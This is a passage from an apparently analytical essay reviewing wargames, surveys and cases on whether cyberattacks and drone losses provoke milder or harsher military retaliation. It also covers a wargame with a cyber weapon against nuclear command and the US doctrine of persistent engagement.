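| Armed attack by insurgents sponsored by Iran | Any military operation against Iran | 29% | 9% |

(The published menu lists eight replies, but these expected figures fit a menu of seven, so the researchers presumably treated the two kinds of sanctions as one.)

Sukin and Hedgecock compare the cadets' responses with random choice to argue that the menu of options didn't create their result. For the cyberattack by the sponsored insurgents, random choice would give 43% de-escalation, 14% proportional replies and 43% escalation. The actual figures were 16%, 30% and 54%. After an armed attack by the same group, cadets escalated much less than they would have by choosing at random.

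This shows that the cadets weren't choosing at random, but not that they reacted more aggressively to cyberattacks. The labels alone can produce a gap even when people choose deliberately. If every cadet wanted a kinetic strike on the insurgents regardless of the type of attack, all of them would count as escalating after a cyberattack and none would after an armed attack. They would also easily pass the test for non-random choice, though the weapon had no influence on them.

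The actual cadets used physical force less often after a cyberattack. In the army version, about 27% escalated after the cyberattack, roughly what random choice would produce, which also weakens the claim that deniable weapons generally provoke escalation. Escalation most clearly exceeded chance when the attacker used both a cyberattack and a proxy.

Sukin and Hedgecock's findings held when they instead defined escalation by the weapon alone or the target alone. But these definitions have the same problem. A cadet who reads about an armed attack can't choose a more serious kind of weapon, so the weapon-only definition can't record escalation after an armed attack.

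They reply that this reflects reality, because a state near the top of the escalation ladder has fewer ways to climb. They have a point, since a government that has suffered a missile strike can't escalate by moving from code to explosives when the enemy has already done so. But it can still fire a hundred missiles in return for one, or invade. The menu offered only "a kinetic operation" against a state, which covers everything from a single missile to a long bombing campaign, so a cadet who wanted to hit Iran ten times as hard as Iran had hit the United States would have been counted as choosing a proportional response.

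Whether a physical strike in reply to a hack counts as escalation depends on whether one takes a means-based or an effects-based view. If damage determines how serious an attack is, a strike that injures twelve people is a proportional reply to a hack that injured twelve. Sukin and Hedgecock's rule counts it as escalation because they rank visible, physical attacks above equally harmful hidden ones. They cite surveys of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India in which visibility affected how intense an action seemed. Their ranking is reasonable, and most governments would probably see a move from hacking to bombing as crossing a significant threshold. But they built the rule on the assumption that the weapon matters, so the higher rate of escalation can't be independent evidence that it does.

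Some details of the story may also have affected the comparison. In every version, the attackers had "just crossed the Somali border", which is odd for a cyberattack and may have made a physical reply seem more natural. "Casualties" can also mean either wounded or dead, so cadets may have pictured deaths after the armed attack and injuries after the cyberattack, and therefore thought the armed attack did more harm.

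Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians, and 61.5% of this group agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that their views are still useful because junior officers in the field may help decide how to respond to a small attack. But much more senior officials would decide whether to bomb Iran.

In Hedgecock and Sukin's two studies, covertness lowered support for retaliation in 2023, but the cadets supported a military response about equally after both kinds of attack. The results probably differ because the 2023 respondents read about varying degrees of certainty, whereas most of the cadets knew from the story whether Iran was involved. An attacker may avoid retaliation altogether if it leaves real doubt, but it should expect a response if it relies on a transparent excuse, though probably against its proxies or its computers.

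A fairer test of the cadets' result would let people choose the size of a strike as well as its type, and ask whether they regard their own reply as escalation. Researchers could then compare how much force people want after each attack without first ranking the weapons.

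## What do drones show about attacks in which no one is lost?

Most hacks kill nobody and cause no visible destruction, so it is hard to tell which of these makes people lenient. Attacks on military drones help to separate the two. A missile that hits a drone causes an explosion and leaves wreckage, and there is often little doubt about who fired it, but nobody dies because the crew is on the ground far away. If governments still respond mildly, the lack of deaths may be enough to restrain them. A firebreak between code and explosives can't explain the mild response, because the attacker used a missile.

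### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia responded much more harshly (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Remote Controlled Restraint*). It bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean, and announced sanctions.

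These incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Russia had disowned the drone, so it couldn't retaliate without admitting that it had lied. (*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a report from the think tank CNAS, still calls the drone only "presumed" Russian.) The jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and a combat jet is usually a bigger military loss than a drone. Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, so it is hard to say how many of the later strikes were retaliation.

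In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack that, according to American officials, hurt Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The absence of a crew evidently mattered more than the price of the aircraft, since a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs far less than the drone, at about $17 million.

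Inkstick Media argues that the shootdown didn't start a broader war because the drone had no crew. That is plausible, but we can't know what Trump would have done if a pilot had died. His public explanations may also leave out other motives. Trump said the next day that he had called off airstrikes after hearing that they might kill 150 people, so the expected Iranian deaths may have mattered as well as the absence of American deaths.

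In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, and the United States mobilised a large force. But when communist states shot down American drones during the Cold War, Washington generally refused to acknowledge the loss, even after those states had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. Visible damage therefore doesn't always force a government to respond, and a government can disown a drone more easily than a captured pilot.

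### Seven teams and one missile

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a US Air Force reserve officer, built an experiment around this contrast in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond.

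In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, a US ally. The wreckage falls in Katunia. Four randomly chosen teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four crew members died. Everything else was the same, including the weapon and the certainty about who had fired it.

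| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The split is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those would be exactly the three teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

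The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player asked where to "bury the survivors", and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. But they still wanted to respond, because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher alert level or a show of force. The absence of a crew lowered the intensity of the response much more than its likelihood.

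Players who had lost a crew talked differently. One, an Army colonel, said, "The gloves are off." On one team, a cyber operations officer argued for moving forces into position first and using them only if Katunia didn't change its behaviour. The others overruled the officer and chose to strike a single missile site. These teams also considered sanctions and cyber operations but generally thought them too weak a response to four deaths. The idea that cyber operations help governments avoid escalation may therefore hold when a government has lost a machine, as in 2019, but not when it has lost people.

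Anger explains only part of the difference. Lin-Greenberg found that players mainly discussed practical aims, such as preventing the next attack and preserving the country's reputation. They thought a drone was too cheap to justify risking war, a judgment that a calm official could also reach.

Every attack on a crewed aircraft in the game killed four people, so we can't tell whether the teams were responding to the deaths or to Katunia firing at people.

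### When the pilot survives

In a survey, 158 US military officers read that a rival had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was dead, captured or rescued. They chose one of five responses, scored from 1 (no action) to 5 (a limited airstrike on the missile site). The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

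Lin-Greenberg's 2019 dissertation gives detailed results for a smaller sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public. The figures below for the public combine the version with a weak rival and the version with a strong one, which produced similar patterns.

| Aircraft lost | Officers: average response | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public: average response | Public choosing an airstrike |
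| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crewed, pilot dead | 4.2 | 57% | 3.5 | 27% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 3.7 | 26% | 3.4 | 21% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 3.7 | 32% | 3.2 | 16% |
| Drone | 3.1 | 21% | 2.6 | 8% |

(The dissertation prints an average of 3.9 for officers who read about a rescued pilot, but its own counts give 3.7.)

People wanted a harsher response when the pilot was rescued than when the aircraft was a drone, although nobody died in either case. In the public sample, this gap was about 70% as large as the gap between the drone and dead-pilot versions. The officers' results point the same way but are much less precise, because only about 20 officers saw each version.

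Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people put the pilot's survival down to luck. If so, attacks without deaths should not all be treated alike. A hack that opened a dam might draw a forceful response even if everyone downstream escaped, while one that stole files would not. Researchers would have to test this with hacks, because the drone surveys leave open other explanations, such as that respondents may have assumed the crewed aircraft was more expensive.

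The restraint may also be weaker outside the United States. In 2016, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people whether they would approve of shooting down a rival's next military aircraft, crewed or not, after the rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft. Of 259 Americans, 64% approved if the lost aircraft was crewed and 23% if it was a drone. A separate group of 656 people, many with military experience, answered similarly. But among 263 Indians the difference was not statistically significant, and they were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that Indians are used to border clashes because of the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir.

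### Presence and visibility

The drone studies suggest that danger to people matters, but they don't suggest that visibility is unimportant. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, surveyed foreign policy experts in the United States, Singapore and India to build an escalation ladder that includes newer weapons. Sukin and Hedgecock cited this survey. Actions that were more physically present and more visible ranked higher on the ladder.

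The experts' ranking supports the means-based view because it depended on how a state used force. A hidden hack would therefore probably rank below a drone shootdown, even if both killed nobody. However, the ranking measures how serious an action seems to the experts, not how they would respond to it. Presence and visibility also tend to occur together, as when troops cross a border, so it is hard to tell how much each affects the ranking.

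### Do drones make missions more likely?

Milder responses to each loss may not reduce conflict overall if states send more drones into danger. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers whether they would advise attacking a rival's chemical weapons laboratory, given a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the US forces involved. 63% would advise the mission with drones, compared with 31% with a crewed bomber and 8% with ground troops. In a separate wargame about a reconnaissance flight, six of seven teams sent only a drone. The seventh sent a crewed aircraft with the drone because it thought Katunia was less likely to fire at the crewed one.

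The public's preferences are less clear. The type of force made no significant difference to whether 303 Americans would launch the laboratory mission. A larger survey asked about approval instead. If success was likely, 77% approved of using drones and 53% approved of using ground troops. If success was unlikely, approval of drones fell to 40%, so the chance of success mattered more than the risk to American forces.

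*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes a series of survey experiments on American attitudes. In one, respondents read a mock news story about a US plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to ground troops.

But people who read that a government has chosen drones may infer other things about the conflict, such as how dangerous it would be for soldiers. Walsh and another political scientist, Jared McDonald, tested this in a follow-up, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020). They repeated the comparison between drones and ground troops but led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two. This seriously challenges the claim that drones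 make the public more willing to support force, though it doesn't explain away the officers' preference for drones.

Evidence from real presidents is suggestive but thin. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) estimated how willing George W. Bush and Barack Obama were to take risks by analysing the verbs they used during the war in Afghanistan. The researchers' summary, *How Will Trump Wage War?* (Political Violence at a Glance), reports that the more cautious Obama relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

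With only two presidents, it is hard to separate personality from everything else that changed. Walsh and Schulzke report that strikes in Pakistan jumped from at most four a year to about 36 in 2008, while Bush was still in office. That year, new rules let operators attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, without first identifying a leader. These strikes also hit militants, who can't retaliate as a state can, so they are weak evidence of whether a president would send drones against China or Russia.

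### More shootdowns, milder replies

The other side is also more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg asked the officers what the strongest appropriate response would be to an armed aircraft that approached a coalition base and didn't answer radio calls. If the aircraft was a drone, 51% would shoot it down, compared with 10% if it had a crew. In a public sample, the figures were 36% and 9%. Several officers reasoned that destroying a drone would send a message without killing anyone.

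Events in 2025 looked similar. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* says that Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory and that member states typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

The net effect of drones depends on whether the milder replies outweigh the extra missions and shootdowns. As a rough illustration, suppose officers on both sides behave as the surveyed officers said they would, and each has 1,000 opportunities to launch a mission. For the last row, also suppose the pilot of a crewed aircraft dies.

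| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missions launched | 630 | 308 |
| Aircraft shot down | 323 | 32 |
| Airstrikes in retaliation | 68 | 18 |

Each drone loss is much less likely to lead to an airstrike, but there are almost four times as many airstrikes in total with drones. Based on the public's answers, there would also be more airstrikes with drones, 1.3 to 2.5 times as many depending on the survey version.

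These numbers aren't a forecast, because they combine answers about three different situations, some from only about 20 officers, and rest on the assumption that officers would choose the strongest response they would accept. But they show that retaliation can increase overall even if the response to each loss is restrained.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) is more optimistic. It draws on the games and surveys, as well as American and Israeli drone operations, to argue that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts. It acknowledges a "moral hazard", since leaders who think using drones carries little risk may get into more confrontations. A publisher's summary on New Books Network (*Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*) goes too far in saying that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people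 commonly argue.

The experiments also cover only a single loss, whereas real rivals can keep shooting down drones. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses start to impair military operations, and countries with small drone fleets to reach that point sooner.

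## Are weapons used more when they seem unlikely to provoke?

The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were more willing to launch a mission when it put only drones at risk. The stability-instability paradox suggests that attackers may reason similarly about hacking and launch a cyberattack where they would not have dropped a bomb.

Frequent use becomes overuse when each attack seems low-risk to the state that launches it, but the attacks together raise the total risk of a serious conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bombing has a 10% chance of starting a war and a cyberattack has a 1% chance. A government that launches one cyberattack instead of one bombing cuts the risk of war from 10% to 1%. If it launches 20 cyberattacks instead, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one starts a war is about 18%, which is higher than the risk from the bombing.

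A government may overlook this because other countries bear some of the risk. In the model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018), each attacker's aggression encourages the others, but no attacker has a reason to consider the extra attacks when deciding whether to strike. A government may also misjudge how the victim will see the attack, and one large wargame gives some evidence of this.

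### A cyber weapon against nuclear forces

Schneider and colleagues ran the International Crisis Wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About seven in ten players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

Each team played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State incited an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared that it now ruled the region and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

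Every team received two handouts. From one, it learned whether it had a cyber weapon against Other State's nuclear command, control and communications, the system through which leaders order a launch. From the other, it learned whether Other State had the same kind of weapon against it. The researchers assigned the handouts at random, which produced four groups. The team's weapon had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. It was fairly covert, though investigators might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long access to the system would last.

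| Group | Used the cyber weapon, first scenario | Used it, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the weapon only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and faced one | About half as many | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Faced one only | – | Over 30% planned to* | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | – | Over 30% planned to* | 28% | 0% |

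(*This figure combines the two groups without the weapon. No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario.)

Most surprisingly, almost a third of the teams without the weapon planned to attack Other State's nuclear command, even though their handout told them they had no access to it. Many of these teams built their whole plan around the attack. Schneider and colleagues think this suggests that people have too much faith in cyber weapons. They may be right, but the handout could also have given players the idea by mentioning the access they lacked. Some advertisements had also said that the game concerned new technologies, including cyber operations.

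### Why did players think it was safe?

Many players who used the weapon called it a "less escalatory option". They thought it was less visible than an air strike and harder to trace. Some teams grouped it with special forces raids, which they apparently also considered a smaller step than bombing or invasion. In a Hoover Institution article, Schneider adds that the weapon seemed too valuable to leave unused because it might soon stop working.

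But players most often said they used the weapon to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. They might have done so even if they had expected a furious response. Every version of the weapon was equally covert, so we can't tell from the game how much its apparent safety increased its use. To find out, researchers could tell half the teams that Other State would identify the attacker immediately.

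Players also wanted the weapon to provide both secrecy and a way to send a message, which are hard to combine. One team planned to keep its attack "undercover" while showing that it could defend itself. Another planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, admit it, and give Other State three hours to withdraw before a nuclear attack. A government that wants to deny an attack can't also use it to send a message, unless it expects the enemy, but not the public, to work out who did it.

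The victim may not see the weapon as mild. One team that both had the weapon and faced one authorized lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked its command system, and planned to tell Other State so. Most teams with the weapon were willing to carry out that kind of attack in the second scenario, and many believed it carried little risk of escalation. One team's plan isn't much evidence of how governments would respond, and the threat may have been a bluff, but it shows how an attacker could badly misjudge the risk.

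### Alerts, air strikes and nuclear attacks

Schneider and colleagues found that teams that had the cyber weapon and didn't face one were more likely to plan air or naval strikes on Other State's nuclear forces. If the weapon had replaced more violent ones, teams that had it should have planned fewer conventional strikes.

In the second scenario, 43 teams described a plan to disable or destroy those forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, and four planned other attacks without it. These counts somewhat overstate the weapon's influence because they include teams that planned to use it without having it, and because a team already determined to strike would have wanted every available means. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence.

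Schneider and colleagues think the weapon encouraged these strikes by offering a temporary advantage. A state that can stop its enemy from launching for a few hours, but doesn't know when it will lose access, has a reason to send its bombers quickly. They connect this to what the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem. The attacker then puts its own nuclear forces on alert in case the enemy retaliates. Almost 90% of teams with the weapon put their forces on alert in the second scenario. In the first scenario, the difference in alerts between teams with and without the weapon was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

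The difference in nuclear use probably isn't due to chance. The percentages imply that about nine teams launched a nuclear attack, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If half the teams had the weapon and it made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% amounts to only about three teams, which is too few to tell whether facing the same weapon kept any team from using nuclear weapons.

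### Teams that feared losing control

Among the teams that faced the cyber weapon but did not have it, none launched nuclear weapons for fear of losing the ability to use them. Many researchers had expected the greatest danger to come from this vulnerable side, because a state that fears hackers will disable its nuclear weapons may launch them while it still can. In this group, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work, which gave them a reason not to start a nuclear war.

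Other responses were more dangerous. A nuclear launch normally requires an order from top leaders, so an enemy can prevent one by cutting their link to launch crews. Some teams tried to prevent this by giving lower-level commanders advance authority to launch, or by letting machines launch without an order. One team referred to "dead hand orders", meaning arrangements to retaliate even if nobody is left to give the command. In the Hoover Institution article, Schneider says some teams turned to automation or artificial intelligence to launch on warning of an attack.

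These measures make the enemy's cyber weapon less useful, and teams hoped that announcing them would deter its use. But they also mean that a nervous officer or a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The cyber weapon therefore raised the risk of nuclear war before anyone used it, because the other side knew it existed.

Vulnerability did restrain some teams from hacking. In the first scenario, teams whose opponent also had the weapon used it about half as often as teams whose opponent didn't, which suggests that they feared retaliation in kind. In the second, almost all of the vulnerable teams used it, and many cited their own vulnerability as the reason. One team assumed that its system was already compromised and attacked Other State's to buy time. Healey and Jervis predicted this pattern for an acute crisis.

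### How far can we trust the game?

Each group had only about 29 teams, and some teams played just the first scenario. The weapon was also far stronger than anything a government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it would be realistic only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

The game gave players such a strong cyber weapon because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour. If players had ignored even this one, the weapon's weakness could not have been the reason. But the effect was large, so we learn that people will use an extraordinary cyber weapon, and much less about whether they would use an ordinary one.

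The weapon's strength also makes it harder to call players overconfident, because their handout said it would probably succeed. Better evidence of overconfidence is that players treated the two handouts differently, although these described their own weapon and the enemy's in nearly identical terms. Many teams planned to repair their own vulnerability, despite being told that it was unclear how to do so, but they rarely seemed to worry that Other State might repair its own.

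The order of the scenarios may also have inflated use of the weapon in the second one. Many teams that held it back in the first scenario said they were saving it. The second scenario was the last, so they had nothing to save it for. A real government would have to consider whether it might need the weapon later.

### Why were players in earlier games more reluctant?

Hacking evidently became a more ordinary choice in later wargames. In the Naval War College games of 2011 to 2016, American officials were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. In the first scenario of the later International Crisis Wargame, 40% of teams hacked military targets, 30% hacked civilian ones, and 33% put nuclear forces on alert.

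Higher stakes explain part of the difference. Players in the later game had to defend their own territory, and use of the special cyber weapon rose sharply once Other State invaded. But higher stakes can't explain why so many teams hacked in the first scenario, when most relied on diplomacy and sanctions and used their armed forces mainly for defence.

Attitudes toward hacking may have changed by the time of the later games, which began in 2017. Schneider told The Record that during the first Trump administration, the president delegated authority for offensive cyber operations to US Cyber Command. Players may therefore have come to see hacking as a normal military tool. To test this, researchers would have to rerun one of the old games with new players.

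The change in players is a less convincing explanation. The earlier games used American government experts and leaders, while the later one also included students, business people and non-Americans. But nuclear and cyber experts used the special weapon too, and Schneider has found that experts and other players generally handle crises in similar ways. A fuller breakdown by nationality and expertise could still reveal differences.

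The weapon itself probably matters most. In the earlier games, the United States had powerful conventional forces and many other ways to hurt an enemy. In the later game, the two countries were evenly matched, and the cyber weapon gave one of them an advantage that might prevent a nuclear attack. This fits Schneider's suggestion that American players held back because they had little to gain from hacking. But when researchers asked players how they would have acted against a stronger or a weaker enemy, at least 40% said they would have hacked more in either case, which doesn't fit this explanation.

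The games' results may also differ less than they seem to. In five of the six earlier games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional strikes had caused destruction. In the second scenario of the later game, 85% of teams planned air attacks, so most of the hacking there also accompanied bombing. Each team wrote a single plan, so it is hard to tell whether the hacking or the bombing would have come first.

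### Do voters prefer cyberattacks?

Leaders might still hold back if they expected voters to object to hacking. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested this with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Respondents read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the US military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships.

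In this conjoint experiment, four features of each strike varied:

- the target was Chinese or Russian
- the weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear
- the chance of success was 65% or 95%
- the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people

Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair. The researchers could then compare a cyberattack with a bombing that had the same chance of success and killed about as many people.

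When respondents had to choose, they favoured cyberattacks over every other weapon. The ratings show how large the differences were:

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
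| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Massive" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Respondents rated cyber weapons only very slightly higher than conventional ones, and the difference could be due to chance. On average, they neither approved nor disapproved of either, but they clearly disliked nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The advantage also seems to shrink as more people die. Allison and colleagues' estimates imply that cyberattacks were about 0.17 points more popular than conventional ones when the strike killed "some" people, but only about 0.01 points more popular when it killed "many" or "a massive amount". This drop falls just short of statistical significance, but it fits the train experiment, in which people were more lenient towards a cyberattack only when it killed nobody. Shandler, Gross and Canetti likewise argued in *A fragile public preference for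 cyber strikes* that people would stop preferring cyber strikes once they saw how destructive hacking can be.

Fear of retaliation doesn't explain how respondents ranked the weapons. About 87% expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost exactly as many expected one after a chemical strike, which they liked far less. They expected cluster munitions to provoke China most, yet preferred them to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues conclude that people judge a weapon mainly by its category, which they associate with ideas about cruelty and indiscriminate killing. But the question didn't ask how severe the counterattack would be, so respondents may have expected a milder one after a hack.

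The experiment can't show that cyber weapons make the public more willing to attack, because respondents had to choose one strike from each pair and couldn't reject both. The results show which weapon people would pick once a government had decided to use force.

### Satisfying the public without a war

A leader who threatens force and then does nothing may suffer politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Shandler (2026) argues in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* that a cyberattack lets leaders avoid this. In a survey experiment, participants judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. They considered even a brief, inconsequential cyberattack forceful enough to fulfil the president's threat.

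This helps a leader who made a rash threat and wants to avoid a war. It may also make such threats more common, since a leader who can fulfil them with a token hack risks less by making them. Rivals would then have less reason to believe that a threat of force will lead to bombing. Shandler's experiment studied how the public judges a president after an attack, so it doesn't measure either effect.

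A hack can also satisfy the public only if the public learns about it. A participant in the CSIS exercises objected to a covert reply for this reason. But the more publicly a government takes credit for an attack, the harder it is for the victim to ignore it or call it an accident. A government that uses hacking in the way Shandler describes therefore gives up some of the secrecy that made wargame players think hacking was safe.

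### Overuse or restraint?

A government that launches a cyberattack instead of a bombing is usually showing restraint, provided the hack does less harm. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) takes this hopeful view, describing cyber operations as "off-ramps to war". But a government that hacks when it would otherwise have protested or imposed sanctions has escalated. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the government would have done without the cyber weapon.

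*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) used the International Crisis Wargame to test whether cyber operations replace other means, support them or add something new. Before a war, players mainly used cyber operations alongside diplomacy, to influence how others saw the crisis. Once fighting had escalated, players used them to support military operations. Overall, cyber operations neither replaced much violence nor added much.

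The special weapon against nuclear command was different, because it came with more plans to strike nuclear forces. This is the clearest sign of overuse in these games, because players chose an option they considered low-risk and it led to some of the most dangerous plans.

Recent wars also provide little evidence that hacking replaces bombing. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Hamas launched its first cyberattacks 12 minutes after it began its assault on Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel seems to have waited nearly a week after its first airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 before launching a major cyberattack. But looking only at wars would miss any case in which a hack replaced one.

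The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns that a cyber operation meant to defuse a crisis could escalate it instead, and that governments have no direct experience to rely on. Because the victim can't see the attacker's intentions, it may think a hack meant to avoid a bombing is preparation for one, especially if the hack disables radar or military communications.

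Victims can make hacking look riskier for the attacker by threatening to punish it, though players in *Tantalus* seldom did so. Booth and Reddie add that AI tools are making it easier to start hacking, which makes deterring casual attackers more valuable. If the number of attackers grows faster than the risk from each attack falls, the total risk will rise even if every attacker prefers hacking to bombing.

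## Does constant low-level hacking stabilise a rivalry or wear restraint down?

Since 2018, the United States has acted on the theory that hacking its rivals more often will make cyberspace calmer. US Cyber Command, which runs American military hacking, calls this doctrine persistent engagement. Its forces confront adversaries in cyberspace continuously instead of waiting to respond to attacks. Supporters expect each side to learn from the constant contact what the other will tolerate. Critics expect each operation to give the other side a reason for a bolder one, gradually wearing down restraint.

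### Why the United States stopped waiting

For about two decades, American officers thought about hacking much as their predecessors had thought about nuclear weapons. They expected other countries to leave a country alone if it had powerful cyber weapons and was clearly willing to use them. Deterrence may have helped to prevent a catastrophic attack, but it didn't stop smaller ones. Foreign hackers stole secrets, damaged companies and interfered in an election without clearly justifying a war. Marks reported that the Obama administration usually responded with sanctions and indictments, which carried little risk of starting an exchange of cyberattacks. General Paul Nakasone, who took over Cyber Command in 2018, thought this left the initiative to others. He wanted to turn the command "from a response force to a persistence force".

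The doctrine took shape that year. In March, Cyber Command published a vision that called for fewer constraints on its operations. Its forces would "defend forward" and pursue attackers across networks, to make adversaries spend more on defence and attack less. In August, a classified presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, delegated authority to launch operations. The Pentagon and Cyber Command could now start them without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a news digest for government contractors. In September, the Defense Department's cyber strategy adopted the term "defend forward", meaning to disrupt malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. In practice, that means working inside foreign networks.

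In its *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), published the same month, the White House still promised to "deter and, if necessary, punish" malicious hackers. Supporters of persistent engagement also expected it to deter rivals eventually, by frustrating their operations one after another. The doctrine therefore has several aims, and it could achieve one of them while failing at the others.

### The case for constant contact

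Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, of the University of Cincinnati, supplied much of the theory. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Networks keep rivals in constant contact. An army has to cross a border to reach its enemy, but a hacker is always one connection away.
2. The terrain keeps changing, because engineers fix old flaws and introduce new ones. A state that holds back gives up the initiative to states that don't.
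3. Threats of force can't solve this. Rivals design their operations to do damage short of anything that counts internationally as a use of force or an armed attack, and many small gains can add up to a large one.
4. A state should therefore act continuously, by exposing its rivals' tools and getting in the way of their operations.
5. Repeated contact teaches both sides what the other will accept. Since neither wants a violent conflict, they settle on tacit lower and upper bounds. Fischerkeller and Harknett call hacking within those bounds "agreed competition".

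The third step is convincing, and it matches the stability-instability paradox. The threat of war won't deter database theft if nobody will go to war over it.

The fifth step is the weakest. Schelling argued that tacit limits hold best when they are all-or-nothing, like "no gas". The upper bound of agreed competition may be that clear if it is set at killing people, but most limits below it are matters of degree, such as how long a bank's website may stay offline. Rivals also hide their operations, and a government can't learn a limit from an intrusion that it didn't notice or that it blamed on someone else.

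Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar who served in the US military's first cyber command in 1998, and Neil Jenkins developed a test of whether the doctrine works, which Healey and Jervis summarise. Supporters expect the doctrine to change rivals' behaviour substantially, so anything less than a strong reduction in attacks suggests that it isn't working. If attacks become much worse, the doctrine may be provoking them.

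The test is easy to run because it needs only the direction and size of the trend, but the trend has other causes. American teams that search more networks will find more intrusions even if rivals launch no more of them, and a war elsewhere could raise or lower the number of attacks on the United States. The theory of agreed competition needs a further test, because rivals could keep hacking at the same rate while respecting its limits. The theory would fail if rivals repeatedly crossed limits they had previously observed. Its supporters would have to name those limits beforehand, since they could otherwise describe any violation as part of the bargaining.

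### When does hacking feed on itself?

Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis think the answer depends on feedback. A system is stable if pushing it in one direction creates pressure back towards where it started, and unstable if the push leads to further movement in the same direction.

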